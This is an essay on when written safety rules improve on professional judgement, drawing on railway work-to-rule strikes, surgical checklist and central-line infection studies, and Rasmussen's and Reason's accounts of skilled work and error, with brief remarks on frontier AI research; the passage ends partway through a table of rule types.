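# Safety rules and professional discretion: when written procedures make work safer, and what this means for frontier AI research

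## Safety rules, violations and discretion

A safety rule is a written or agreed requirement meant to keep people's behaviour within safe limits. A building firm's order that everyone on site wear a hard hat is a safety rule, and so is a custom among electricians that nobody touches a cable until a second person has checked that it is dead. Such rules apply in factories, hospitals, aircraft, power stations and laboratories. Provan and Rae (2019), in an Australian reference work for safety professionals, call rules and procedures "central instruments" of the field.

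Safety scientists, who study how accidents happen and how organisations prevent them, disagree about how much written rules and skilled judgement each contribute to safety, and where. Eric Marsden explains in his foreword to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024) that French-speaking researchers have a term for each. *Sécurité réglée* is safety that comes from careful design and from people following the rules. *Sécurité gérée* is safety that comes from skilled people on the spot who can cope with the unexpected. Hardly anyone thinks either is enough alone.

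### The basic terms

A procedure is a written sequence of steps for doing a task, such as the checklist of hydraulic pumps, landing gear and flaps that airline pilots run through before landing. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, observed that no technical obstacle kept airlines from automating such a list, yet none had fully done so. Approaches differ in timing and workload, so somebody has to fit the steps to each one.

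Rules vary in how much they leave to people's judgement. A prescriptive rule leaves little, because it specifies the required action or equipment in advance, such as toe-boards of a given height on scaffolding, whereas "Drive safely" leaves nearly everything to the driver. But even a prescriptive rule needs some interpretation. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams ask of the hard-hat rule who has to approve the hat, whether visitors count as personnel, and whether the site includes the office.

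Discretion is the authority and ability of a trained person to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case. A pilot uses discretion when she drops a minor task during a crisis to make time for a vital one. A trainee who is allowed to decide but doesn't know how lacks discretion, and so does a veteran who knows what to do but would lose her job for doing it.

Compliance means acting as the rule requires, but the paperwork can mislead. Dekker reports that when an aircraft mechanic signs off a repair, supervisors take the signature to mean that the mechanic followed the applicable procedures, while mechanics take it to mean that they finished the job despite missing tools, missing parts and too little time.

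A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, whereas an error is unintended. A mechanic who misreads the manual and overtightens a bolt has made an error. If she knows that the manual calls for a calibrated wrench but tightens the bolt by feel because none is within reach, she has committed a violation, though she means no harm and may do none. Violations range from habitual corner-cutting to a single departure in an emergency. Researchers working for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, separated the two because managers had plenty of material on accidental errors but little practical advice on deliberate breaches, which the researchers considered a significant cause of many industrial accidents.

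The mechanic's bolt is also a workaround, an informal way of getting a task done by going around a rule or control that obstructs it. Dekker describes aircraft mechanics teaching their workarounds to one another and writing them down in unofficial documents. The mechanics take pride in this behaviour as a mark of expertise, though to an outsider it looks like routine disobedience.

### How rules became central to safety

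The case for rules is largely historical. Le Coze, in the opening chapter of the 2024 volume, begins with the factories of the industrial revolution, where competition gave employers little reason to slow production to protect workers from injury. States responded with laws and inspectors. Rules about falls, confined spaces, live cables and moving machinery are part of that long effort, which he considers a success because safety improved in countries that tightened and enforced their laws.

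Trains and steamships then put passengers at risk too. In 1842 a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon, in France, killing fifty-five passengers. Many people could not get out because the controller had locked the carriage doors after departure. Railway staff then stopped locking the doors. When the Titanic sank in 1912, it had 20 lifeboats, about half of what the people aboard needed. A later change to the design rule gave steamships enough boats for everyone.

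People usually tell these two stories to show why rules matter, and they do show it. But on Le Coze's account, the passengers died without anyone having to break a rule. The practice at Meudon was itself dangerous, and the lifeboat rule required too little. In each case the remedy was a better rule, and the knowledge needed to write it came from the disaster.

In the second half of the twentieth century, the same approach spread to nuclear power stations, civil aviation, chemical plants and space flight. Le Coze finds it hard to imagine their present reliability without rules, standards and compliance. This view is reasonable, but it is an argument from plausibility, and he adds that the success has been incomplete. In France, where the law has covered workplace safety for decades, more than 700 people died at work in 2021, excluding suicides and deaths while travelling to work.

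Making rules has since become almost automatic. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) noted that tragic accidents now lead to rules even for hill walking, canoeing and swimming. After an industrial accident, one of the first questions investigators ask is whether somebody broke a rule, and anyone who did is easy to blame. Hale and his colleagues were therefore surprised at how little anyone had written about how to decide which rules an organisation needs, how to word them, and how to keep them up to date.

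### Work as imagined and work as done

Whoever writes a rule has to picture the task. Safety researchers call that picture "work as imagined" and the task as people actually carry it out "work as done". French ergonomists had long described the same gap between "prescribed work" and "real work".

The gap between written rules and normal practice is easiest to see in a work-to-rule, when a union puts pressure on an employer without walking out by telling its members to follow the rulebook exactly. Time described one such campaign by some 300,000 British railway workers, who began to apply all 240 regulations in the British Railways rulebook. Guards made elaborate checks of doors and couplings and counted the contents of the first-aid kits. Drivers took 25-minute tea breaks, which left trains standing between stations. For several days about half of the country's passenger trains ran late or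 not at all, though the workers were also refusing overtime, so following the rules did not cause all of the disruption. Time also reported a similar campaign by British postal workers. Their drivers, who normally double-parked at the railway terminals, waited for legal spaces at the kerb, and the mail missed its trains.

According to Hansard (1968), the official record of debates in Parliament, the MP Sir J. Langford-Holt asked the Minister of Transport to direct British Railways not to issue rules whose strict application would nearly bring the system to a standstill. Mr. Carmichael answered "No" for the government.

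*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which draws on decades of research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, explains why following all the rules can stop the job, and many later writers have adopted its explanation. Rule writers usually consider one task at a time and cannot foresee every local circumstance, while workers have several tasks going at once. People therefore almost never follow rules to the letter. Even in nuclear power operation, where procedures are about as strict as anywhere, studies have repeatedly found that operators modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons of workload and timing.

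Lord Denning, one of England's senior judges, saw the matter differently. In April 1972 the railwaymen began another work-to-rule. *Railwaymen told to hold ballot*, a newspaper report, describes London commuters so angry that police had to come to several stations. The dispute reached the Court of Appeal in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*. Denning held that the railway runs efficiently and safely when staff read the rules reasonably, fit them together and apply them as usual. It halts only when they read the rules unreasonably, as when a driver takes far too long to examine his engine. The men were also ignoring a rule that required them to make every effort to keep trains moving and avoid delay.

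Denning's reading of the rules is a good objection to the popular moral of the work-to-rule, that rulebooks are nonsense which sensible people ignore. The court was deciding a question about contracts, not safety, but his reading holds regardless. It also supports a good deal of Rasmussen's view, because a driver who must examine his engine for a *reasonable* time has to rely on his own experience and the custom of the railway to know when to stop. The strikes are therefore evidence that a rulebook needs judgement to work. They are much weaker evidence about safety, since the accounts describe late trains and undelivered letters, and a slow railway may well hurt fewer people than one that runs on time.

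### A question that evidence can answer

Hale and colleagues argue in *Safety regulation* that whenever a person faces a hazard, someone has to decide what to do. If nobody higher up has decided in advance, the person at the hazard must decide on the spot, in effect making up a rule for the moment. Situations differ in who decides, how far ahead, and with what knowledge. Comparing these differences is more useful than asking whether rules or judgement make work safer in general, which cannot be settled because every rule needs some judgement.

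Evidence can help show for which tasks, people and states of knowledge a written rule lowers the risk of harm more than leaving the decision to the person doing the work, and for which discretion lowers it more.

A rule can raise or lower risk. Dekker describes two ways for things to go wrong. People can stick to a procedure when circumstances call for something else, or they can depart from it and get the departure wrong. Pressing people harder to comply should reduce bad departures, but it makes people more likely to follow a procedure that does not fit the situation. A rule makes work safer when the bad improvisations it prevents would have done more harm than the rigidity it causes. This balance will differ between newcomers and veterans, and between routine tasks and tasks that never repeat. It also depends on whether the rule specifies an action, a way of deciding or a result to achieve.

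Researchers have tended to see safety rules either as limits that authorities impose from above or as something that experts build and adapt as they work, a contrast Hale and Borys draw in *Working to rule, or working safely?* Each view may be right about some workplaces. Le Coze warns against applying one industry's conclusions to another, because aviation spends heavily on the training and engineering that make its rules fit the work, and construction, with its very different business model, does not have the same options.

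Exploratory research is a hard case for either view. Rasmussen allowed that rules imposed from above can work in stable conditions, where the people writing them can analyse the task beforehand. A researcher is often doing the task for the first time. Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zürich who contributed a chapter to Le Coze and Journé's volume, distinguishes uncertainty that comes from chance from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. People can reduce the second kind by finding things out, but they can also add to it by entering new situations, which is more or less what researchers do.

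Dekker's account of American aircraft carriers gives some support for letting researchers rely on their judgement instead of rules. When the navy introduced heavier and more capable aircraft, there were no written procedures for fitting them into the ship's routines, so crews worked it out at sea and the rules came afterwards. Carriers nonetheless have a remarkable safety record. But those crews launched and recovered aircraft repeatedly and quickly saw the results. The people who train and test frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of their time, partly learn what a model can do by building it and trying it out, so the experts whose judgement would replace the safety rules lack knowledge, as do the people who write them.

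### Kinds of evidence

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some teams to work under a new rule while others continue as before. If the groups are large enough and their results differ, the rule is the most likely cause, because little besides chance determined which teams got it. Trials isolate the effect of a rule better than any other method. But they need outcomes that are common enough to count, such as infections or skipped steps, so they can't be used to study reactor meltdowns.

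Before-and-after figures, which compare a company's injury rate in the years on either side of a new rule, are much easier to find. But training, equipment and the reporting of injuries may change in the same years. Organisations also often add rules just after a serious accident, as Hale and colleagues point out in *Safety regulation*, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one whether or not the rules change. Le Coze's comparison between countries with strict and lax laws calls for similar caution, since those countries may also differ in their wealth and industries.

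An accident inquiry reconstructs a single event in detail. Investigators can usually establish how the harm came about, as with the locked doors at Meudon, but they are much less able to establish that violations cause accidents in general. Dekker cites a 1987 study that Lautman and Gallimore did for an aircraft manufacturer, in which they identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that safe flights may contain just as many deviations. If crews deviate from some procedure on nine flights out of ten, and the deviations are harmless, then about nine in ten of the flights that crash will also include one. To learn whether deviations matter, one has to know how common they are on flights that land safely, which an inquiry does not examine. Rasmussen pointed out that because people deviate from the rules all the time, investigators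 will easily find a violation after any accident, and someone to punish for it.

Ethnography fills in some of what inquiries leave out. The researcher spends a long time at a workplace, watching people and asking them to explain what they do. Iszatt White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, studied rule violation in road maintenance, where small gangs work at scattered sites with pneumatic drills, grass strimmers and petrol-driven compactors. Safety failures there tend to cause frequent minor harm, or damage from noise and vibration that appears years later, so they rarely attract an inquiry, although the industry's total number of deaths is high. Fieldwork can show which rules people break and what they think they gain by it. It cannot measure how much more dangerous this makes the work, because it covers too few cases and usually has no comparison group.

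Organisations also publish descriptions of their own rules. This is common in a young field like frontier AI, where companies write many of the safety rules themselves. A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised and how its managers picture the work, but finding out what staff do day to day requires checking records or observing the work.

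## How written rules prevent accidents, and how strong the evidence is

Some of the best-measured safety rules come from hospitals, where infections and deaths after surgery happen often enough for researchers to count them. One is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, nineteen items that an operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Another is a short list of precautions for using a central line, a catheter that ends in or near the heart and can let bacteria into the bloodstream. Doctors following it wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, avoid the vein in the groin if they can, and remove the line once the patient no longer needs it.

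### How a rule can lower risk

People can use a rule to pass on a lesson. After the fire at Meudon, other railway staff could learn to leave carriage doors unlocked without having a disaster of their own. Research findings can also become rules. Patients get fewer wound infections if they receive antibiotics shortly before surgery, so the team has to confirm that the patient had them within the last 60 minutes. A nurse can ask about this without having read the research. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier studies in which well-timed antibiotics cut these infections by 33 to 88%.

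Most surgeons know about antibiotics, but they can forget to give them or assume that someone else has. When Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. Better memory was probably not the only reason, because three of the hospitals also started giving the antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were frequent.

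Rules also make people predictable to one another. Drivers can pass each other at speed because they all keep to the same side of the road. In the pause before the incision, everyone in the operating room gives their name and role. The surgeon then says how long the operation should take, how much blood the patient may lose and which steps are critical, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. If the patient starts to bleed, the team already has some idea of who will do what. Haynes and colleagues think these briefings probably helped patients, but they could not measure how often teams held them.

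It is easier to make a good decision before anything has gone wrong. If a patient may lose half a litre of blood, the team has to arrange adequate access to the veins before the anaesthetic, so nobody has to hunt for a vein while the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The study gives this plausible reasoning little support. Among patients likely to bleed that much, the share with the right lines in place at the incision rose from 58% to 63%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

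A written rule can also give junior staff grounds to object. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe a project in Michigan's intensive care units (ICUs) in which staff stopped anyone who skipped a precaution while inserting a central line, except in emergencies. But a rule alone does not give juniors much power. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, studied the English attempt to repeat that project. A junior doctor told them that he had inserted lines wearing only gloves because a consultant, the senior doctor in charge, would not let him do it any other way. Juniors who resisted could expect a miserable day. In another unit, where the lead consultant was passionate about the precautions, nurses felt able to order junior doctors to wear gowns and masks.

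### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The eight hospitals were in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 surgical patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after, each until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first. Major complications, including death, fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%. Deaths alone fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

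The absolute risk difference is one rate minus the other. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, a difference of 4.0 percentage points, or 40 fewer patients in every 1,000. If the checklist caused the whole difference, teams had to use it on 25 patients to spare one of them a major complication. The death rate fell by 0.7 points, or about one life for every 143 patients. That nearly halved the rate, but the number of lives saved by halving a death rate depends on how high it was to begin with. In a hospital where one surgical patient in 1,000 dies, halving the rate would save one life in every 2,000 operations.

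These effects are very large for a nineteen-item list, and the study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues compared the same operating rooms before and after introducing the checklist, because staff who moved between rooms would have brought it into any control rooms. Something else might have improved over the same period, so they kept the study under a year to make that less likely, and they checked that changes in the mix of operations did not explain the result.

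The staff also knew they were in a study, and people often do better when they think someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). A data collector was in the operating room for 37.5% of the patients, and adjusting for this did not change the result. This is reassuring, but everybody at these hospitals knew about the project even when no observer was in the room. Each hospital had also agreed to take part, had a local project leader, and had received a report on its own weak points before the project began.

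The results at individual hospitals are more informative than the average. At the hospital labelled site 5, wound infections fell from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%, while the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. This is what we would expect if the checklist worked by getting antibiotics to patients on time. At site 1, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, but staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, so those steps can't explain the improvement. Site 1 had no formal team briefings before the study, so the new briefings may be the reason, but chance and extra effort are hard to rule out.

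### Mandatory checklists in Ontario

Hospitals around the world adopted surgical safety checklists quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this to study nearly every hospital in the province that did surgery. They asked each hospital when it had introduced its checklist, then used health records to compare a three-month period before that date with a three-month period after it. The analysis covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

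The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

The checklist may still have saved lives. The death rate was 0.06 percentage points lower with it, or six fewer deaths in every 10,000 operations. If the difference was real, it came to about 64 lives in three months across the province, which is well worth a few minutes of talking. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from about a fifth fewer deaths to 3% more. Urbach and colleagues therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but they can rule out, at least for Ontario, anything like the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

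Ontario may have had less room for improvement. Three-fifths of the operations were day cases and a fifth were on eyes, so few patients were in much danger. But Urbach and colleagues also looked at riskier groups, and found that the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. These falls were proportionally no larger than the overall one, and they weren't statistically significant either.

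The two studies' findings on deaths conflict less if one looks only at rich countries. In the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. Most of the evidence that the checklist saves lives came from the poorer hospitals. The findings on complications are harder to reconcile, since complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the high-income hospitals and barely changed in Ontario. This may partly be because Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss more complications than a trained person reading charts does.

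In an article for the health-care publisher Longwoods, a group that included people involved in introducing the checklist across Canada argued that the Ontario study was unconvincing. They objected to its retrospective method and feared that its publication would harm patients. The objection to the method has some force for complications, but not much for deaths, which hospital records count fairly reliably. An existing trend towards safer surgery does not help the critics either, because it would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

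The Ontario results also show how published studies can give a misleading picture. After introducing the checklist, six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked reliably effective. Urbach and colleagues suspect that something like this happened elsewhere, because hospitals are more likely to publish improvements than disappointing results.

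### Central lines in Michigan and England

The Michigan project covered 103 ICUs with 85% of the state's ICU beds. Pronovost and colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 at 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, which means at least half of the units reported no infections. The average before the project was higher than the median because a few units had high rates.

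The study had no control group because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Forty-eight units had no data from before the project, mostly because they started immediately. Leaving out the units with gaps in their data did not weaken the result. By the last months, the infection rate in the 53 units with continuous data was about 85% below its starting level, after adjusting for differences between hospitals.

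The checklist was one of several measures, and the researchers did not try to separate their effects, so its own contribution is unknown. Each unit also got a cart stocked with the supplies for inserting a line, so staff did not have to search for them. Team leaders had coaching, a conference call every other week and two statewide meetings a year. Staff saw their own infection figures every month. Pronovost and colleagues wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock the antiseptic chlorhexidine. When the project started, 19% of the hospitals had it in their central-line kits, and six weeks after the letter 64% had it in their carts. The units were also introducing a programme to improve their safety culture and a daily sheet of goals for each patient.

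Between April 2009 and March 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a programme that recruited more than 200 ICUs. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) evaluated it. The units joined in four successive groups, and those still waiting served as a comparison, which Michigan had lacked.

The English units matched Michigan, with a final average of 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. But infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined the programme, and among patients infected outside intensive care, where the programme had no role. In *Matching Michigan*, Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. The size of that trend is a little uncertain. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later paper on national surveillance, gives a 60% fall but notes that hospitals varied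 greatly in how they detected and reported infections.

Without the waiting units for comparison, the English programme would have looked very successful. The Michigan result may still have been real. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, a later randomised trial outside Michigan found that infections fell faster in hospitals with the programme. Another study compared 95 of the Michigan project's hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. In *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (2017), the nurse Cristobal Padilla Fortunatti reported 1.52 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in a unit that adopted similar precautions, against 3.48 in the control group. That study was small and not randomised, but its result also favours the precautions.

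### Why the results differ

English units had much less room to improve. The first group to join started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, about half of Michigan's starting rate. The health department had made the main precautions national policy in 2007. Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 19 units for about 910 hours and saw staff following most of these precautions in every unit, including two that had not joined the programme. The English study therefore provides little evidence about whether the precautions prevent infection, but it does suggest that a programme promoting them adds little where most people already follow them.

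Many English staff resented the earlier infection policies as harsh and coercive, yet they washed their hands and used chlorhexidine. This also complicates the popular explanation that a rule works when staff adopt it willingly and fails when someone imposes it. Some of the difference between England and Ontario may come from what hospitals had to report. English hospitals had to report certain bloodstream infections, such as those caused by the resistant bacterium MRSA. Ontario's hospitals had to report how often they used a checklist, and ticking a box is much easier than preventing an infection.

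Ontario's hospitals reported 92% compliance with the checklist in the first three months and at least 98% afterwards. An editorial published with the Ontario study, by Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, was sceptical of these figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. His doubts seem reasonable. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. In England, staff in eight of 17 participating units understood that they were meant to use the central-line checklist during the insertion rather than fill it in later as a record, but staff in only two units consistently used it that way.

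At the Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had far lower odds of dying than patients treated before it was introduced, while those whose teams completed part of it or none did no better. Urbach and colleagues, who report these results, think selection explains much of this difference, so it may not show that the checklist works whenever people really use it. A team whose patient is bleeding to death has less time for a checklist than a team with a healthy patient. The patient's condition may explain both the blank form and the death.

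Training and teamwork are another likely reason. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that had found large benefits by 2014 either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario did not require formal team training. Of its 101 hospitals, 97 reported some special intervention or educational programme, but nobody standardised what these involved.

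Michigan's units had regular contact with one another for months. English units attended two short training events, and the organisers gave up on conference calls because so few people joined. Dixon-Woods and colleagues judged that the programme had transformed one of the 17 participating units, strengthened existing efforts in five and made little difference in 11. In the transformed unit, staff discovered that their infection rate was far worse than they had thought. A young consultant then had senior nurses watch doctors, including consultants, insert lines and encouraged the nurses to interrupt. Elsewhere, senior doctors often thought the problem was already solved, or disliked the programme's advice on hats and masks, for which they saw little evidence.

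Nobody has shown which of these differences mattered most, but they make it unwise to expect a rule that worked for keen volunteers to have the same effect when a government imposes it. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that a surgical checklist works. The evidence for the central-line precautions is stronger because it includes earlier research on each precaution and a randomised trial of a programme built around them.

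### Counting only the crashes

People cite aviation most often as proof that standard procedures save lives. Part of the evidence is Lautman and Gallimore's study, which identified pilots' departures from procedure as a primary factor in many accidents. How strongly the study supports the claim depends on how often pilots also depart from procedure on safe flights, as Dekker points out, because the same accident record is consistent with very different levels of risk.

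Suppose investigators find that crews deviated from procedure in 60% of crashes. If crews deviate on only 30% of all flights, those flights crash three and a half times as often as the others. But if crews deviate on 80% of all flights, those flights crash less than half as often as the others.

Even a full record of ordinary flights would not show whether departing from procedure causes harm, for the same reason that the Dutch checklists didn't. Crews may depart from procedure more often in bad weather or when an engine is malfunctioning, and these conditions are dangerous in themselves.

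A fair reply to Dekker is that an investigator who calls a departure a primary factor is claiming that it contributed to the crash, not just that it happened on the same flight. If a crew does not lower the landing gear and the aircraft lands on its belly, the connection is clear without a survey of safe flights. Lautman and Gallimore's finding is therefore reasonable evidence that following a procedure would have prevented some accidents. It is poor evidence of how much safer flying would be if pilots always complied, not least because accident files leave out flights on which a departure prevented a crash.

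## Which tasks a procedure can govern

The surgical checklist covers things that a team already knows how to do but might miss. It leaves out instructions for cutting or sewing, which surgeons don't need, and advice on conditions that nobody has seen before, which no list could supply. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed a theory of skilled work that helps explain why written steps suit some parts of a job better than others. He had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to the blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (Surfing Complexity, 2026).

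Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance by what guides a person's actions at the time. The names can mislead, because all three require knowledge in the ordinary sense.

### One restart in three modes

Suppose a pumping unit in a chemical plant has shut down automatically and an operator has to restart it. The operator controls the flow with a valve and measures it with a flowmeter, the instrument Rasmussen used in his illustration.

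While the valve is closed, the meter should read zero. If it shows a flow, the operator recalibrates it. This is rule-based performance, in which the operator recognises a situation and applies a rule he already has. He may have learned the rule from experience, a colleague or a written instruction. He can state the rule but need not understand why it works.

Once the meter reads zero, he starts the pump and opens the valve, watching the needle and turning the wheel until the flow is right. If he has done this many times, his performance is skill-based. He decides to bring the flow up, and his hands adjust the wheel without conscious control, much as they steer when he rides a bicycle. He would struggle to explain how he knows when to ease off.

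On another day, he recalibrates the meter and it still shows a flow through a closed valve. He knows no rule for this, so he has to work out what is happening. Perhaps there is a leak. His performance is now knowledge-based. He sets an explicit goal, thinks of possible plans and tests them, either on the plant or in his head with a mental model of the pipes. The needle may point to the same place as it did before he recalibrated the meter, but he now treats it as evidence about the plant instead of a cue to act.

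People switch between these modes constantly and often combine them. A driver who steers without thinking will deliberately take more care on a slippery road. Over months of practice, people also turn reasoning into rules and rules into habits. An operator who discovers why the meter misbehaves has a rule for next time, and a trainee who starts by reading the restart instructions will eventually do most of the job without them. Rasmussen therefore thought that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance was blurred and depended largely on a person's training and attention.

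### The errors that belong to each mode

The psychologist James Reason built his classification of errors on Rasmussen's three modes. Slips and lapses are errors in skill-based performance, where the plan is sound but the person fails to carry it out as intended. An operator who means to open one valve and turns the one beside it has made a slip, and an operator who forgets a step has had a lapse.

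In a mistake, the person does what he meant to do, but the plan is wrong. Rule-based mistakes occur when people work from known rules. A teaching slide by Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow lists three ways to make one: misjudging the type of situation, applying the wrong rule, and misremembering the right one. Knowledge-based mistakes come from reasoning with incomplete or false beliefs, often under a heavy workload. Rasmussen adds that people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once. They prefer a chain of simple steps and seldom go back to try a different line of thought.

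Mistakes are harder to notice than slips, as Reason explains in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Somebody who turns the wrong valve soon sees that the result is not what he intended, but somebody with a wrong plan may see everything go as intended for a long time. According to *Human Error Types*, an aviation-safety reference page, people detect and correct roughly 70% of skill-based errors, 50% of rule-based errors and 25% of knowledge-based errors. These figures are second-hand, and I would not rely on the exact percentages, but their order is what Reason's argument predicts.

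### What written steps can add

Written procedures add little to routine tasks that workers have practised. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sees no point in telling a skilled tradesman in writing how to use a screwdriver. Procedures that cover such work tend to offer only general advice, such as a reminder to proceed with caution.

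Errors in routine work also need a different remedy. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, a study of junior doctors, found that most of their errors in practical procedures were slips or lapses. A common one was leaving the tourniquet on a patient's arm after inserting a cannula, a thin tube, into a vein. These doctors presumably knew that the tourniquet has to come off, so a rule saying so would teach them nothing. Having a colleague check the arm before the doctor leaves might help, as might a tourniquet that is hard to overlook. The checklist's question about antibiotics is this kind of check.

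Equipment can do the same job. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. The master had no direct way of knowing whether the doors were shut, and the ship's custom was to report only problems, so he took silence to mean that all was well. Managers had earlier refused to install warning lights on the bridge because of the cost. The company later fitted them to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. The lights would have shown the master that the doors were open without relying on anyone's memory, though they would not have fixed the shortage of officers that Reason also blames. Vicente and Rasmussen generalise the idea in *Ecological Interface Design*, arguing for displays that support all three modes and never force people into a more demanding one than the task requires.

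Procedures fit recognised situations best, and Reason finds that they are most common there. Somebody has already worked out which action suits which situation, so the operator can look it up instead of remembering it or reasoning it out. This should prevent memory errors and some wrong choices of rule. For example, some of the junior doctors decided to order an electrocardiogram before checking that the patient's airway was clear, and a fixed order of examination guards against that. But the doctor still has to recognise which situation she is in. A flawless procedure for the wrong illness may do more harm than having none, because it gives her a reason to stop thinking about the diagnosis.

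Reason reports a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England whose results roughly fit this picture. Procedure use was about 80% for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30% for solving problems, even safety-critical ones, and 10% for maintenance. We would expect the low figure for problem-solving if procedures help little there. The maintenance figure may be low for other reasons. For example, fitters may know the work by heart or have poor instructions. The figures are also self-reported, and only 58% said they had the procedure open in front of them while they worked.

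### When nobody has written the answer

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania faced a combination of faults that their procedures did not cover. One of them, Mr. Frederick, later told Congress that he had interpreted a high water-level reading according to the emergency procedure and concluded that the system held too much water. The reactor was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open. His colleague Mr. Faust described the staff weighing several procedures and trying to find the proper one, which he said "has not been written, in fact." Rasmussen used this testimony to show how hard it is for people to stop looking for a rule that does not exist.

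Written rules can still help in unfamiliar situations. The instructions for the pumping unit could include a rule to leave the pump off and call an engineer if the meter still shows a flow after recalibration. Nobody has to know the cause of the fault to write that rule. The operator can follow it, and someone with more time and knowledge can work out what is wrong while the unit is in a safe state.

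Chernobyl is the strongest case for rules that require operators to stop at a fixed limit. In April 1986 the operators shut down one safety system after another to complete an electrical test, in what Reason calls "apparent ignorance of the basic physics of the reactor". Once the power had fallen below 25%, the plant was in a dangerous condition. The operators would have done far better to obey a limit than to rely on their own judgement. But managers must respect the limit too, and the Chernobyl test plan itself called for disconnecting the emergency cooling system. Stopping must also be safe, which it isn't for a pilot in mid-air or a surgeon halfway through an operation.

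A foreseeable emergency can also be unfamiliar to the person in it. Reason describes a fatal accident that has happened several times. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline, and one climbs into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. His colleague has learned to radio for help and stay out, but he has never faced the situation. He jumps in and the fumes overcome him too. The rule was right and he knew it, so better wording probably would not have saved him, but realistic drills or a barrier across the pit might have.

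### Action, process and goal rules

Rules also differ in what they specify. Hale and Swuste (1998) distinguished three types, which Hale and colleagues explain with examples. An action rule specifies what to do, or what state things must be in. A process rule specifies how to arrive at a decision, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before any new task. A goal rule specifies the result and leaves the method open, such as a regulator's limit of 200 tons on the mercury a factory may release each year.

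Action rules are easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a machine has its guard without waiting for an accident. But they have more exceptions, and it takes more of them to cover the same range of work. Goal rules have few exceptions but give less guidance, especially when they are vague. A manager given a mercury limit only has to work out how to meet it. If the rule is instead that the workplace must be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", the manager must also work out what that means.

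Gudela Grote, in her chapter of Le Coze and Journé's volume, proposes five steps for choosing among these types:

1. Analyse how much uncertainty the situation contains.
2. Choose a type of rule that leaves people as much flexibility as that uncertainty requires.
3. Consider how willing the people concerned are to deal with uncertainty, comparing professions or levels of seniority, since nobody can write a rule for each individual.
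4. Monitor how the rule works in practice, ask for feedback, learn from violations that turned out well, and abolish outdated rules.
5. Fit all this into a general policy on when the organisation wants to reduce uncertainty and when it should accept more of it.

The second step contains the conditions for each type. The table pairs them with invented rules for the pumping unit.

| Uncertainty about the right action | Type of rule | Example |
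|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Detailed action rule | Check that the meter reads zero while the valve is closed. |
| Fairly limited | Action rule with room to adapt | Open the valve over ten minutes, or more slowly if needed. |
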